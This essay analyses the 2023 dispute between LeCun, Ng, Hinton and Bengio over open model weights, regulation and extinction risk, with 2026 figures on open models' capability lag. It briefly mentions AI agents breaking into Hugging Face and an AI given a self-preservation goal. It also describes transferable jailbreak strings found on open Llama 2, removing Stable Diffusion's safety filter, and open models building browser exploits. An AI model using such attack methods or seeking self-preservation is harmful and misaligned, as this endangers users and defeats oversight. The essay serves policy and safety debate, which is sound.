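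Ng also reported in the same letter that some people in the United States wanted to slow the spread of open-source AI because they worried that the country's adversaries would use it for military or economic advantage. He disagreed with them, but he didn't suggest that they were helping large AI companies or that they believed AI might cause human extinction. A government could restrict open models because of a rivalry with China even if nobody had warned about extinction.

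The Bletchley summit did even less to open models, because its declaration created no legal duties. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They did not mention extinction, open source or model weights. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce the risks. They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

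The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a debate about open models, in which participants said that these models might pose particular risks to safety but might also promote innovation and transparency. It lists the issue among the more ambitious policies to return to at later summits. The same list includes a suggestion that governments might presume some models dangerous until their developers had proved them safe. This would matter more for an open model than for a closed one, because a company that sells access to a model on its own servers can release it to a few customers first and gather evidence, whereas publishing the weights makes them available to everyone at once.

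Neither Biden's order nor the EU's draft provisions survived unchanged. In March 2024, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models. That July, the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, published the report that Biden's order had requested. It found insufficient evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended collecting more so that the government could restrict some future models if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed his own order, which encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump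 signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days. The EU kept binding duties for general-purpose models in the final AI Act of 2024, despite objections from France, Germany and Italy. It exempted free and open-source models from some of the documentation duties, but not if they pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Llama 2 was trained with about a twelfth of that number, and the largest Llama 3 model with well over it.

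## The argument over whether releasing model weights is safe

Arguments about who would profit from a ban could not settle whether open release was safe. A chief executive might want to ban the publication of very capable models purely to hurt Meta, but the ban may still be right if one of those models could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus. In late November, Hinton and LeCun were arguing about the size of the danger itself. Hinton complained that LeCun thought the risk of AI taking over was minuscule, according to Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*.

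### LeCun's case for openness

Part of LeCun's safety case, which he made in scattered posts and interviews, was that openness lets many people look for faults. The Peak reported in October 2023 that he thought humanity could control AI through open-source collaboration. The Joint Statement he signed at the end of that month asked for openness partly so that independent researchers could study AI. The idea comes from ordinary software, where outsiders who can read the code often find bugs that its developers missed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument that a wider community has more people and more varied expertise than any one company could employ, and then questions it.

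He also seems to have thought that people using AI for good would outmatch people using it for harm. According to Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*, he had asked on X whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the AI that takes over in the *Terminator* films. Bengio, who opposed this argument, gave the clearest account of it in 2024. Without naming anyone, he summarized it as the view that if everyone had their own human-level AI, the good AIs would win because there are more good people.

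LeCun was most confident that existing models were nowhere near dangerous. In a post from April 2023 that DailyAI reproduced, he wrote that people were "hyperventilating" about AI only because they believed in a "hard take-off", in which a superintelligent system dooms humanity the minute someone switches it on. If progress is gradual, developers have time to notice a dangerous ability while it is still weak. But noticing early helps less with open weights, because developers can't withdraw a published model.

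His last argument was that open platforms would keep a few companies from controlling AI. At the end of October he complained that some technology leaders believed "It's okay if *they* do it, but not okay if the populace does it", as VentureBeat reported. This argument concerns the downside of restrictions, and it could justify accepting some danger in return for spreading power more widely. How much danger there would be depends on whether his other arguments are right.

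### Hinton's post and LeCun's answer

On 31 October, Hinton posted sarcastically about open-sourcing nuclear weapons, mocking the idea that scrutiny would make a dangerous thing safe. He then mocked the argument that defenders would always have more powerful systems than attackers. "The good guys (us) will always have bigger ones than the bad guys (them)", he wrote, so everything should be fine. Benzinga took the post as a reply to LeCun's remark about Skynet.

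LeCun answered that "AI is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities" and that he couldn't see how the comparison was relevant. He later called it "ridiculous" in a discussion that ITPro Today reported in *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*.

A designer's intentions are a poor guide to what other people can do with the design. Chemists develop pesticides to protect crops, and some of the same chemistry can be used to make nerve gas. LeCun made a better argument in the later discussion, saying that any powerful technology can be used for good or bad and that people should ask whether humanity is better off with AI or without it. But Hinton had not proposed doing without AI. A government can let a company offer a model on the company's own servers and still object to the company publishing the weights.

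### How well the comparison holds up

Nobody can count and destroy every copy of a file the way a government can count and dismantle its warheads. The largest version of Llama 2 takes up about 129 gigabytes, according to Seger and colleagues, which would fit on a cheap portable drive. Weights can spread even when the developer tries to restrict access. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and somebody leaked the weights a week later.

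Updates can't solve this problem either. People usually want fixes for ordinary software because the flaws might hurt them. But a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, so anyone who values that ability has a reason to keep the old version. Seger and colleagues gave the example of people who use an image generator to make nude art. A fraudster would have an even stronger reason to refuse an update that blocked fraud. A release is, if anything, more permanent than Hinton's comparison suggests.

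LeCun's argument was much stronger on usefulness, because language models have thousands of peaceful uses and nuclear warheads have almost none. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) described what people gain from having the weights. A hospital or a bank can run a model on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company. Scientists can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire their closed models. Restricting access to warheads takes away no comparable benefits, so a mistaken ban on open models would do far more harm. Still, peaceful uses don't rule out restrictions, as with fertilizer that can be made into bombs.

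Model weights also differ from a nuclear bomb design in the cost of using them. Someone with the bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is very hard to get, while someone who downloads a model has something close to the finished product. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2, and that anyone could run it on rented chips for about $4 an hour. At that rate, the lower estimate would pay for about 48 years of continuous use.

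How much a release helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could have built without it. A small criminal group gains a lot, but a large state gains little because it can train its own model. The advantage also shrinks over time. Seger and colleagues reported that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and in theory only about $450,000 by September 2022. In August 2025, Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI, found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the performance of the best models of the day within a year (*Open-weight models*). Withholding a model may therefore only delay the spread of its abilities, though the delay is still useful if defenders use the time to prepare.

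### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Seger and colleagues borrowed a framework from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who studied when publishing knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. The balance depends on whether each side could have got the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, and how many extra people will work on a defence. It also depends on whether a good fix exists and how easily it reaches everyone who needs it.

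Ordinary software does well on these tests. Attackers can often find a flaw without seeing the code, programmers can usually repair it completely, and automatic updates spread the repair. AI models do worse because researchers often don't know which part of a model causes a bad behaviour, so their fixes tend to be partial, and a developer who releases a model openly cannot make anyone install them. Removing a safeguard can also be much easier than building one. Seger and colleagues noted that a user could disable the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a single line of code. They concluded that openness would increasingly favour attackers, but called this conclusion tentative because the balance varies by model and by use.

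One of their examples supports both sides. Researchers used two open models, one of them Llama 2, to find strings of characters that make a chatbot obey a harmful request. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the open models had given attackers a way into the closed ones. But open weights also let the researchers examine a model closely enough to find and publicly report a weakness that the closed models shared. LeCun could fairly call this an example of many eyes finding a fault, though finding a fault is only useful if someone can then fix it.

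Bengio disputed the argument that good AIs would outnumber bad ones. He doubted that an owner's good intentions would guarantee a well-behaved AI, and he argued that numbers matter little when the attacker can choose a weapon that is hard to defend against. An attacker could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, and the disease would spread exponentially while defenders looked for a cure. Even a thousand friendly AIs might not develop a vaccine in time. Human attackers usually avoid such weapons because the disease could kill them too, but Bengio noted that a hostile AI would not face this danger.

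### Bengio's line between safe and unsafe release

Bengio nevertheless thought in July 2024 that open release might be doing safety more good than harm, because it let academics do safety research and existing systems did not yet seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He objected to treating that as a permanent rule. He asked whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and suggested that anyone who found the answer obvious should think again about publishing the weights of a human-level AI.

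A virus is a better comparison for model weights than a warhead. Its DNA sequence is information that anyone can copy, that can't be recalled once shared, and that is useful for making vaccines as well as weapons. Bengio admitted that he found it painful to ask whether freely shared knowledge is always good.

Bengio thought that elected governments, not chief executives, should decide where to draw the line. This criticism applies to Meta as much as to anyone, since Meta alone decided to publish Llama 2. But a government can draw the line badly or, as LeCun feared, where the largest companies want it. Bengio did not say what level of capability would be too high. An elected government can also only decide for its own country's developers, which matters more now that many of the strongest open models come from China.

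On concentration of power, Bengio accepted that openness gives more people access to AI. But he argued that the cost of training the most advanced systems was growing so fast that only a few organisations could build them, and that those organisations would have immense power even if they published everything. This is a weakness in LeCun's argument, because the public would still depend on a company like Meta choosing to publish its next model. Bengio wanted trustworthy researchers to have controlled access to the strongest models, with technical measures to stop them from taking copies.

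### How much evidence a restriction needs

Seger and colleagues did not think Llama 2 was too dangerous to publish. They wrote that open release had brought substantial net benefits so far, and that existing models arguably fell short of posing the most extreme risks. But they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation could pose them. People sometimes discover a model's abilities months after its release, and users can add others by training it further. Since a developer can't undo a release, they wanted the risks assessed beforehand, including those from changes others might make to the model.

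Seger and colleagues also looked for safer ways to get the same benefits. A company could release larger and larger versions through its own servers and watch how people misuse each one before publishing any weights. It could also give selected researchers deeper access, or pay the public to report failures. These are imperfect substitutes. When OpenAI paid for reports about ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions but said they revealed few problems its own testers had not already noticed. Perhaps there was little left to find, or perhaps people who could only type questions into ChatGPT couldn't look deeply enough. Seger and colleagues also warned that a company that chose its own auditor might choose a friendly one.

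Kapoor and colleagues started from a different question, which was how much danger an open model adds to what already exists. They called this the marginal risk. An open model that gives accurate information about a pandemic virus sounds alarming, but the marginal risk may be small if the same information is a web search away. They proposed six steps for assessing any particular misuse:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
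2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Show what open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven studies of different misuses and judged six incomplete. They said an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't by itself show that open models have made society less safe.

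Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws, because hackers had long used automatic tools for this and defenders could use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let unskilled users make such images of a particular person, people had already suffered from it, and the models could run on a phone. The risk thus depended on the type of misuse, so it was a mistake to discuss "open source" as one thing that was either safe or dangerous, as both sides tended to do in 2023.

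The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Seger and colleagues were mostly concerned with future models, while Kapoor and colleagues were assessing evidence about existing ones. They do differ on what to do while the evidence is poor. Waiting for proof of marginal risk may lead to the publication of a model that can't be withdrawn, but restricting release without proof may sacrifice real benefits to prevent an imaginary harm.

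The marginal-risk method can also miss danger that builds up in small steps. Each new open model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but ten such releases could add a lot of risk. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point as well as with its predecessor helps. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their method can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, and they left out AI takeover scenarios. Their paper is therefore good evidence about scams and hacking in early 2024, but almost no evidence about extinction.

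### Open models in 2026

LeCun's claim that existing models were far from dangerous was easier to defend in 2023, when open models were well behind closed ones. Meta needed more than a year to match GPT-4 with its largest Llama 3 model, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January on its index of general capability.

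The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones on hacking tasks. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as a closed Anthropic model from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched an Anthropic model from November 2025. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier internal tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a similar range for general capability in December 2025, using other organisations' data.

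| Published | Measured by | What the models did | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| December 2025 | AISI, from external data | General capability | 4 to 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |

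The table doesn't show open models steadily catching up. Epoch AI's general figure was no lower in May 2026 than in the previous October, and its hacking figure is towards the top of AISI's range. But an open model can stay four months behind and still become much more capable. In 2023, people could reassure themselves that open models were weaker than GPT-4, but that is no longer true. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model released in April 2026, scored about 152. That is slightly above GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, although the margins of error overlap.

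When closed models improve quickly, an open model only a few months behind can be much less capable. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3, a newer open model, on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3 also helped the testers develop attacks without refusing, so its safeguards did not prevent that kind of misuse.

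Epoch AI's researchers gave a more concrete example in October 2026. Mozilla publishes the code that fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser before the fixed version reaches users, and an attacker who studies the fix can work out the flaw. The researchers used GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. Firefox is open source, and its public code has long let outsiders help find bugs. An attacker can now use a cheap open model to read the same code, and may have a working attack before users get the fix.

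This makes the low marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found for hacking in early 2024 look out of date, though they had warned that such judgements would change as models improved. The tests are much weaker evidence about extinction, because none measured whether an open model could escape human control or help someone kill everyone. LeCun could still be right that no existing model threatens humanity, but the claim that open models are too weak to matter is much harder to defend.

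Defenders use open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thought this overstated the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. If he is right, the lag between open and frontier models matters mainly because it gives hospitals time to prepare. AISI warned that defenders have less time as the lag shrinks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

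## What each side conceded

In 2023 neither LeCun nor Ng accepted that open release was dangerous enough to restrict. They were more willing to concede that the people warning about extinction meant what they said. Some of those people, especially Bengio, made concessions on openness, timing and the power of large companies.

### LeCun

LeCun made his clearest concession after a joke he posted on 31 October in response to Ng's interview. He wrote that at least one big technology company was "open sourcing AI models and not lying about AI existential risk", meaning Meta and implying that others were lying. DailyAI reproduces the post, which ends with a smiling emoji.

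He then added a disclaimer, which VentureBeat quoted the same day: "Lying is a big word that I haven't used." He had used the word in his joke, though only to say who wasn't lying. He also said that some of the tech leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk", but he thought that they were wrong and exaggerated the risk. In his view, an "unwarranted superiority complex" led them to trust themselves with AI but not the public, and to believe that superhuman AI was "just around the corner" and would behave like the language models of 2023.

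LeCun conceded that "some" of the leaders were genuinely worried, which withdraws the strong charge, that they had invented the fear, against at least those leaders. He did not take back his 29 October claim that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying to capture the industry. He gave no names, so it isn't clear which of the three he was excusing.

The disclaimer was a smaller concession than it looks. LeCun had already attributed the leaders' position to a superiority complex in his *Financial Times* interview on 19 October, so he probably thought they were sincere all along. Between the two statements he wrote of "fear-mongering campaigns", which is hard to reconcile with either. His opinion seems to have changed little, but his language got harsher when he was arguing with someone.

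LeCun also accepted rules for AI products and did not claim that AI would be safe without effort. That October, he urged AI scientists who trusted the technology, whom he called the "silent majority," to speak up, and then argued with Bengio on Facebook. According to VentureBeat, he told Bengio that engineers need to design AI systems for safety and that a lot of money was already going into this.

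### Ng

Ng made his main concessions in a letter in The Batch on 25 October. He wrote that he did not doubt many worried people were sincere, that he could not prove AI would never cause extinction, and that there was "much work ahead of us to make it safer and more responsible". The letter came before the interview in which he accused companies of "creating fear", so at most it shows that he did not mean to accuse everyone who was afraid.

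Ng's concession about sincerity was narrower than LeCun's. Ng wrote of "many people" without saying whether any of them ran an AI company, so a reader of his letter could still suppose that every executive who signed the extinction statement was pretending. His remark about making AI safer doesn't address extinction, since someone can want safer AI for other reasons, such as preventing bad medical advice.

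Ng took back most of his admission about proof in the same sentence, by comparing AI with radio waves. A hostile civilisation might conceivably detect radio signals from Earth and come to wipe out humanity. Nobody proposes closing radio stations, even though this possibility can't be ruled out. Ng argued, correctly, that a disaster scenario doesn't justify a law merely because it is impossible to disprove.

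An opponent would reject the comparison because nobody has found any aliens, while companies were deliberately building more capable AI. DailyAI quotes Hinton's warning that they planned to train models with 100 times more computation within 18 months. The people Ng consulted had also pointed to a real precedent, the species that humans have unintentionally driven to extinction. In his mid-2023 blog post *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio counts more than 900 of them in the last 500 years.

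Bengio also distinguished between "unlikely" and "uncertain". He argued that if a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, people should work on the details before dismissing it. Ng compared extinction by AI to an alien attack provoked by radio, which most people think is very unlikely. He needed to show that extinction by AI is equally unlikely, but he just assumed it.

By mid-November Ng had softened his description of the companies. In *Keep Open Source Free!* he wrote that some companies, nonprofits and individuals were "exaggerating AI risks", and he referred back to his October letter, not to the interview. Accusing people of exaggerating a danger is milder than accusing them of creating the fear of it, because it implies that some danger exists. But Ng may not have meant that much by the change of wording, and people can exaggerate on purpose. LeCun had dropped the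 strong charge against some of the leaders, but Ng did not clearly drop it.

In the same letter, Ng granted that open-source AI could do serious harm. "I, too, would hate to see open source used to wage unjust wars," he wrote. He still thought too much would be lost by slowing AI down, and compared AI to electricity, which has far more good uses than bad ones. Bengio had already written that even if most people are decent, a few with violent intentions and access to a very dangerous technology are enough to cause major harm, which is a reason to doubt that AI can be judged by whether its good uses outnumber its bad ones.

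### Bengio

Bengio conceded more than anyone else who was warning about extinction, much of it before the dispute began. In the last question of his FAQ, an imaginary sceptic asks whether talk of superhuman AI is "just hype that serves the interests of a clique" of experts and a small group of companies. LeCun and Ng made a similar accusation months later.

Bengio answered that he was not sure superhuman AI was close. "It could still be decades in the future. I actually hope so," he wrote. He added that policies to prevent a disaster must not "magnify an already unfair concentration of power", for example in a few companies. He therefore accepted that safety rules could concentrate power, as LeCun feared, but not that anyone was using safety as a pretext. He repeated the warning about concentration in an October interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Decoder's *Yoshua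 Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization* summarizes his worry that a few companies could gain economic dominance and perhaps political control.

Bengio made only a small concession on timing. He agreed with the sceptics that AI was still "missing fundamental pieces", but he was 95% confident that superhuman intelligence would arrive in 5 to 20 years. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, he had expected it to take 20 to 100 years. He still hoped for a long delay but thought it unlikely.

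He also gave readers a way to turn their own doubts into a number. They were to assume that regulation doesn't change, and then estimate four probabilities:

- *A*: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if so, someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: if *A* happens, someone gives it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, such as a strong goal of preserving itself.
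- *D*: existing defences protect humanity even if *B* or *C* happens.

The chance of a catastrophe is then roughly

*A* × [1 − (1 − *B*) × (1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*)

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens, if the two are independent. A reader who gives *A*, *B* and *C* a 50% chance each, and thinks defences have a 90% chance of working, gets 3.75%. Lowering *A* to 10% reduces the result to 0.75%. Ng had complained that the worried people he spoke to were vague. Bengio's version is specific enough for an opponent to say which step he rejects, but the result, as with Ng's own calculation for the Senate, depends almost entirely on the probabilities the reader chooses.

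When Bengio's sceptic objects that restrictions would hurt open science and slow down work on AI that could defend people, Bengio replies, "These are important points," and agrees that sharing less information would slow researchers down. He wanted scientists to keep publishing results and code wherever this did not endanger the public. He also accepted part of LeCun's argument about good AIs outmatching bad ones, writing that a large and diverse set of safe AIs should help against a rogue one.

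Bengio still thought governments should consider limiting access to large general-purpose systems that someone could turn into weapons, which would mean not publishing their code or weights. So LeCun was right that Bengio was prepared to restrict the most capable open models. But Bengio wanted neutral international organisations to develop such models, rather than OpenAI or Google.

Bengio had also partly accepted LeCun's comparison with the jet airline industry, acknowledging that it is hard to write rules for a technology before anyone has built it. He answered that monitoring, audits and licences can work without knowledge of the exact design, much as rules on biological agents can work without a list of every pathogen. In the Facebook argument, he admitted that restricting access to powerful systems would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, according to VentureBeat.

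In July 2024 he said that publishing the weights of existing models might be doing safety more good than harm, but this came nine months after the October 2023 dispute with LeCun.

### Hinton, Tegmark and Hassabis

Hinton conceded only that he might be wrong. At a University of Toronto event on 27 October, he said that AI systems would probably take over and that humanity was likely just a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence. "That's my best guess and I hope I'm wrong," he added, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. DailyAI quotes his warning about the next generation of models that "No one knows how powerful they will be". He treated this uncertainty as a reason for alarm, whereas LeCun thought that not knowing what future systems would look like was a reason to wait. The press accounts of the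 dispute do not quote Hinton accepting a danger of regulatory capture, a benefit from open models or a problem with concentrated power.

The sources quote no concession from Tegmark either. LeCun had told him that "you and I" would both regard control of AI by a few companies as a catastrophe, but Tegmark does not appear to have confirmed this. The two were arguing again in late November. Marcus wrote in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* that nearly everything Tegmark said about regulation that week was true.

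Marcus conceded a point, though he wrote that he hated "to give a round to LeCun". He said LeCun was right to doubt whether deep-learning systems understand anything, because Hinton had only an intuition that they do. But he thought LeCun had no argument on regulation and risk. He urged readers to tell European officials that "you don't want big tech to run the world", much the same fear LeCun had used to argue against the rules Marcus wanted.

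Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with "most" of LeCun's comments, which implies that he agreed with some, but NBC Chicago does not report which. He denied seeking regulatory capture but did not discuss whether a rule made in good faith might have that effect anyway. He said that misinformation, deepfakes and bias were problems "that we need to deal with". This partly concedes the point of critics such as Gomez, who thought talk of extinction was drawing attention away from more immediate harms, but it does not address LeCun's complaint.

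### Friendships and headlines

The argument does not seem to have ended any friendships. Besides Ng's photograph from Hinton's retirement party, VentureBeat described one that LeCun posted of himself with Hinton and Bengio, captioned "A reminder that people can disagree about important things but still be good friends." The post fits his view that Hinton and Bengio were helping the lobbyists only "inadvertently", and suggests he did not suspect them of frightening the public for money.

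By mid-November the accusers were mostly making a weaker charge than the one that had started the dispute. They now said that companies were benefiting from a fear many people honestly held. LeCun had accepted that some tech leaders believed their own warnings, and Ng was writing about exaggeration.

People who followed the dispute through the press could easily have missed these concessions. On 1 November, a day after LeCun's disclaimer, Business Insider reported in a headline that Ng had accused Big Tech of "cynically exaggerating the risk of AI wiping out humanity". The article quoted neither the disclaimer nor Ng's acceptance that many worried people were sincere. DailyAI reproduced LeCun's joke about lying without the disclaimer. Even VentureBeat, which printed the disclaimer in full, began by describing LeCun and Ng as thinking the concerns might be a "conspiracy theory" that Big Tech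 was using to consolidate power. Fortune (2023) was still reporting on 5 December that LeCun worried about "fearmongering" by fellow scientists.

The press also divided people too neatly into camps. A news item of 3 November, which the British open-technology group OpenUK (2023) reposted, described a debate over whether open source was dangerous or "simply dangerous to Big Tech’s profit margins". It grouped people worried about existential risk with OpenAI and Anthropic. But Bengio wanted most research to stay open, and DailyAI pointed out that Musk, who had warned about AI for years, criticized OpenAI for becoming closed.

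### Agreement and dispute by mid-November 2023

| Question | What people on both sides accepted | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Were the warnings sincere? | Many were, and LeCun included those of some tech leaders | Whether companies exaggerated the danger on purpose |
| Is concentrated power a danger? | LeCun and Bengio both thought so | Whether regulation would increase it or help to prevent it |
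| Should governments regulate AI? | LeCun, Ng and Bengio accepted rules for its uses | Whether rules should also cover research and the training of large models |
| Is open research valuable? | Bengio agreed that it usually is | Whether anyone should publish the weights of the most capable models |
| Is superhuman AI close? | LeCun and Bengio agreed that something fundamental was missing | How long the gap would last, and whether to make rules before it closed |
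| Could AI cause extinction? | Ng could not rule it out, and Hinton and Bengio were not certain of it | Whether the chance was large enough to justify new laws |

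## Whether the charge about motives holds up

In autumn 2023, LeCun and Ng made four claims about the warnings, sometimes several in one post. They said that companies had invented the fear of extinction, that companies were exploiting a fear other people sincerely held, that the resulting rules would destroy open models, and that the fear was false. Any one of these claims could be true while the other three are false, as the cases below show, though it was easy to accept or reject all four together.

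| Claim | A case in which only this claim is true | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies invented the fear | Executives talk up a danger they don't believe in, legislators ignore them, and the danger turns out to be real | Memos, or accounts of private conversations |
| Companies exploited a sincere fear | Scientists rightly fear AI, and a company uses their warnings to win a law that shuts out a small closed competitor but exempts open models | Lobbying records and drafts of bills |
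| The rules would destroy open models | Legislators listen only to independent scientists, who are right about the danger, and set a threshold so low that it covers every useful open model | The text of the law and the cost of obeying it |
| The fear is false | Scientists make an honest mistake, no company takes it up, and no law follows | Research on AI systems |

The warnings could be true even if Altman stood to gain from them. The most tempting mistake was to draw a conclusion about AI from a claim about companies. Hinton's supporters could make a similar mistake by treating his departure from Google as proof that he was right, when it showed only that he meant what he said.

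People can also debate how a rule would affect open models without knowing anyone's motives. The reporting threshold in Biden's order was more than a hundred times the computation used to train Llama 2. The same argument returned in July 2026, when two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require licences only from companies with very large revenues and spending on AI. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi complained that the first analysis he saw accepted that the bill did not kill open source, but condemned it because a regulator could move the thresholds. He thought such critics would reject any bill capable of stopping a dangerous open model. Both the concern about thresholds and his reply have merit, regardless of who was lobbying.

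### What an interest can tell a listener

A speaker's financial interest in a belief is evidence about how much to trust the speaker, not about whether the belief is true, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that AI seriously threatens humanity. Then an independent scientist gives a warning. If there was an 80% chance that she would warn about a real threat, and a 20% chance that she would warn about an imaginary one, the reader should now think the threat more likely:

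0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

Now suppose the warning comes from a chief executive who would profit from it and had a 90% chance of giving it whether or not the threat was real. The same formula gives 5%, the reader's starting estimate. His warning is not evidence that the threat is real or that AI is safe, so someone who had trusted him and then learned of his financial interest should return to 5% rather than drop to zero.

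"Don't listen to CEOs," LeCun told Axios in 2026, because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Capacity, *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’*, 2026). He was talking about Amodei's forecasts of job losses, but the advice also works for extinction warnings, as long as the listener merely ignores the chief executives and still considers Hinton, Bengio and the thousands of researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys.

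Meta's case for openness calls for the same discount, because Meta gains when other companies build on its models, and it had written a licence that kept its largest competitors out. It also had a long-standing interest in calming fears about AI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, met Musk in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, and brought several of his researchers, including LeCun. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do harm. Meta would therefore probably have called AI safe whether or not it was, so its reassurances are very weak evidence. But this doesn't show that AI is dangerous, or that publishing Llama 2 was a mistake. A reader who ignores Altman because of OpenAI's interests should ignore Meta for the same reason, and look at the arguments about the models instead.

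### Whether the lab heads believed it

The most useful evidence about sincerity comes from statements that did not serve the speaker's interests. Altman wrote in February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *To slow down or not?* in The Straits Times recalls that Musk called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" in 2014, a year before he co-founded OpenAI and nine years before he launched his own AI company. Both men may have had other motives, but they can't have been trying to protect a chatbot from competition with Llama 2.

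Altman had other reasons to sound alarming in 2015. He was about to found a research organisation that promised to develop AI safely, and a frightening forecast may have helped him attract donors and scientists. That June he said AI would probably end the world eventually, but that there would be "great companies" first. He may have been joking, but he had clearly noticed the business opportunity. He could also have believed in the danger in 2015 and overstated it in 2023. Still, the fear existed years before the competition that supposedly led companies to invent it.

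Most heads of the largest technology companies played down the fear of extinction. If that fear was good for their companies, as Ng's interview implied, they should have been spreading it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018, and was still optimistic in December 2023. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". When a television interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but did not answer the question.

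There were exceptions. Sundar Pichai of Google said in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the statement on extinction. But in December 2024, nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology companies, and of the people then running those nine, only Musk seems to have said outright that AI might end humanity.

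Microsoft is the most awkward case for Ng. Of the large companies, it had most clearly backed licensing, yet its chief executive said he wasn't worried. So a company can want licences without frightening anyone about extinction, which somewhat weakens Ng's claim that companies were creating the fear *because* they disliked competition. A cynic could reply that Microsoft left the frightening to OpenAI, its partner, but then the accusation would apply to a few specialised labs and not to large technology companies in general. By August 2026, Ng himself was accusing only a "handful" of labs.

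A few people have reported what the leaders of those labs say in private. Around late 2023, an employee of one leading AI company told a journalist about discussing extinction risk with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", and said that "Usually it's quite a genuine concern." Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and gave a similar account in posts reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Coxon wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt."

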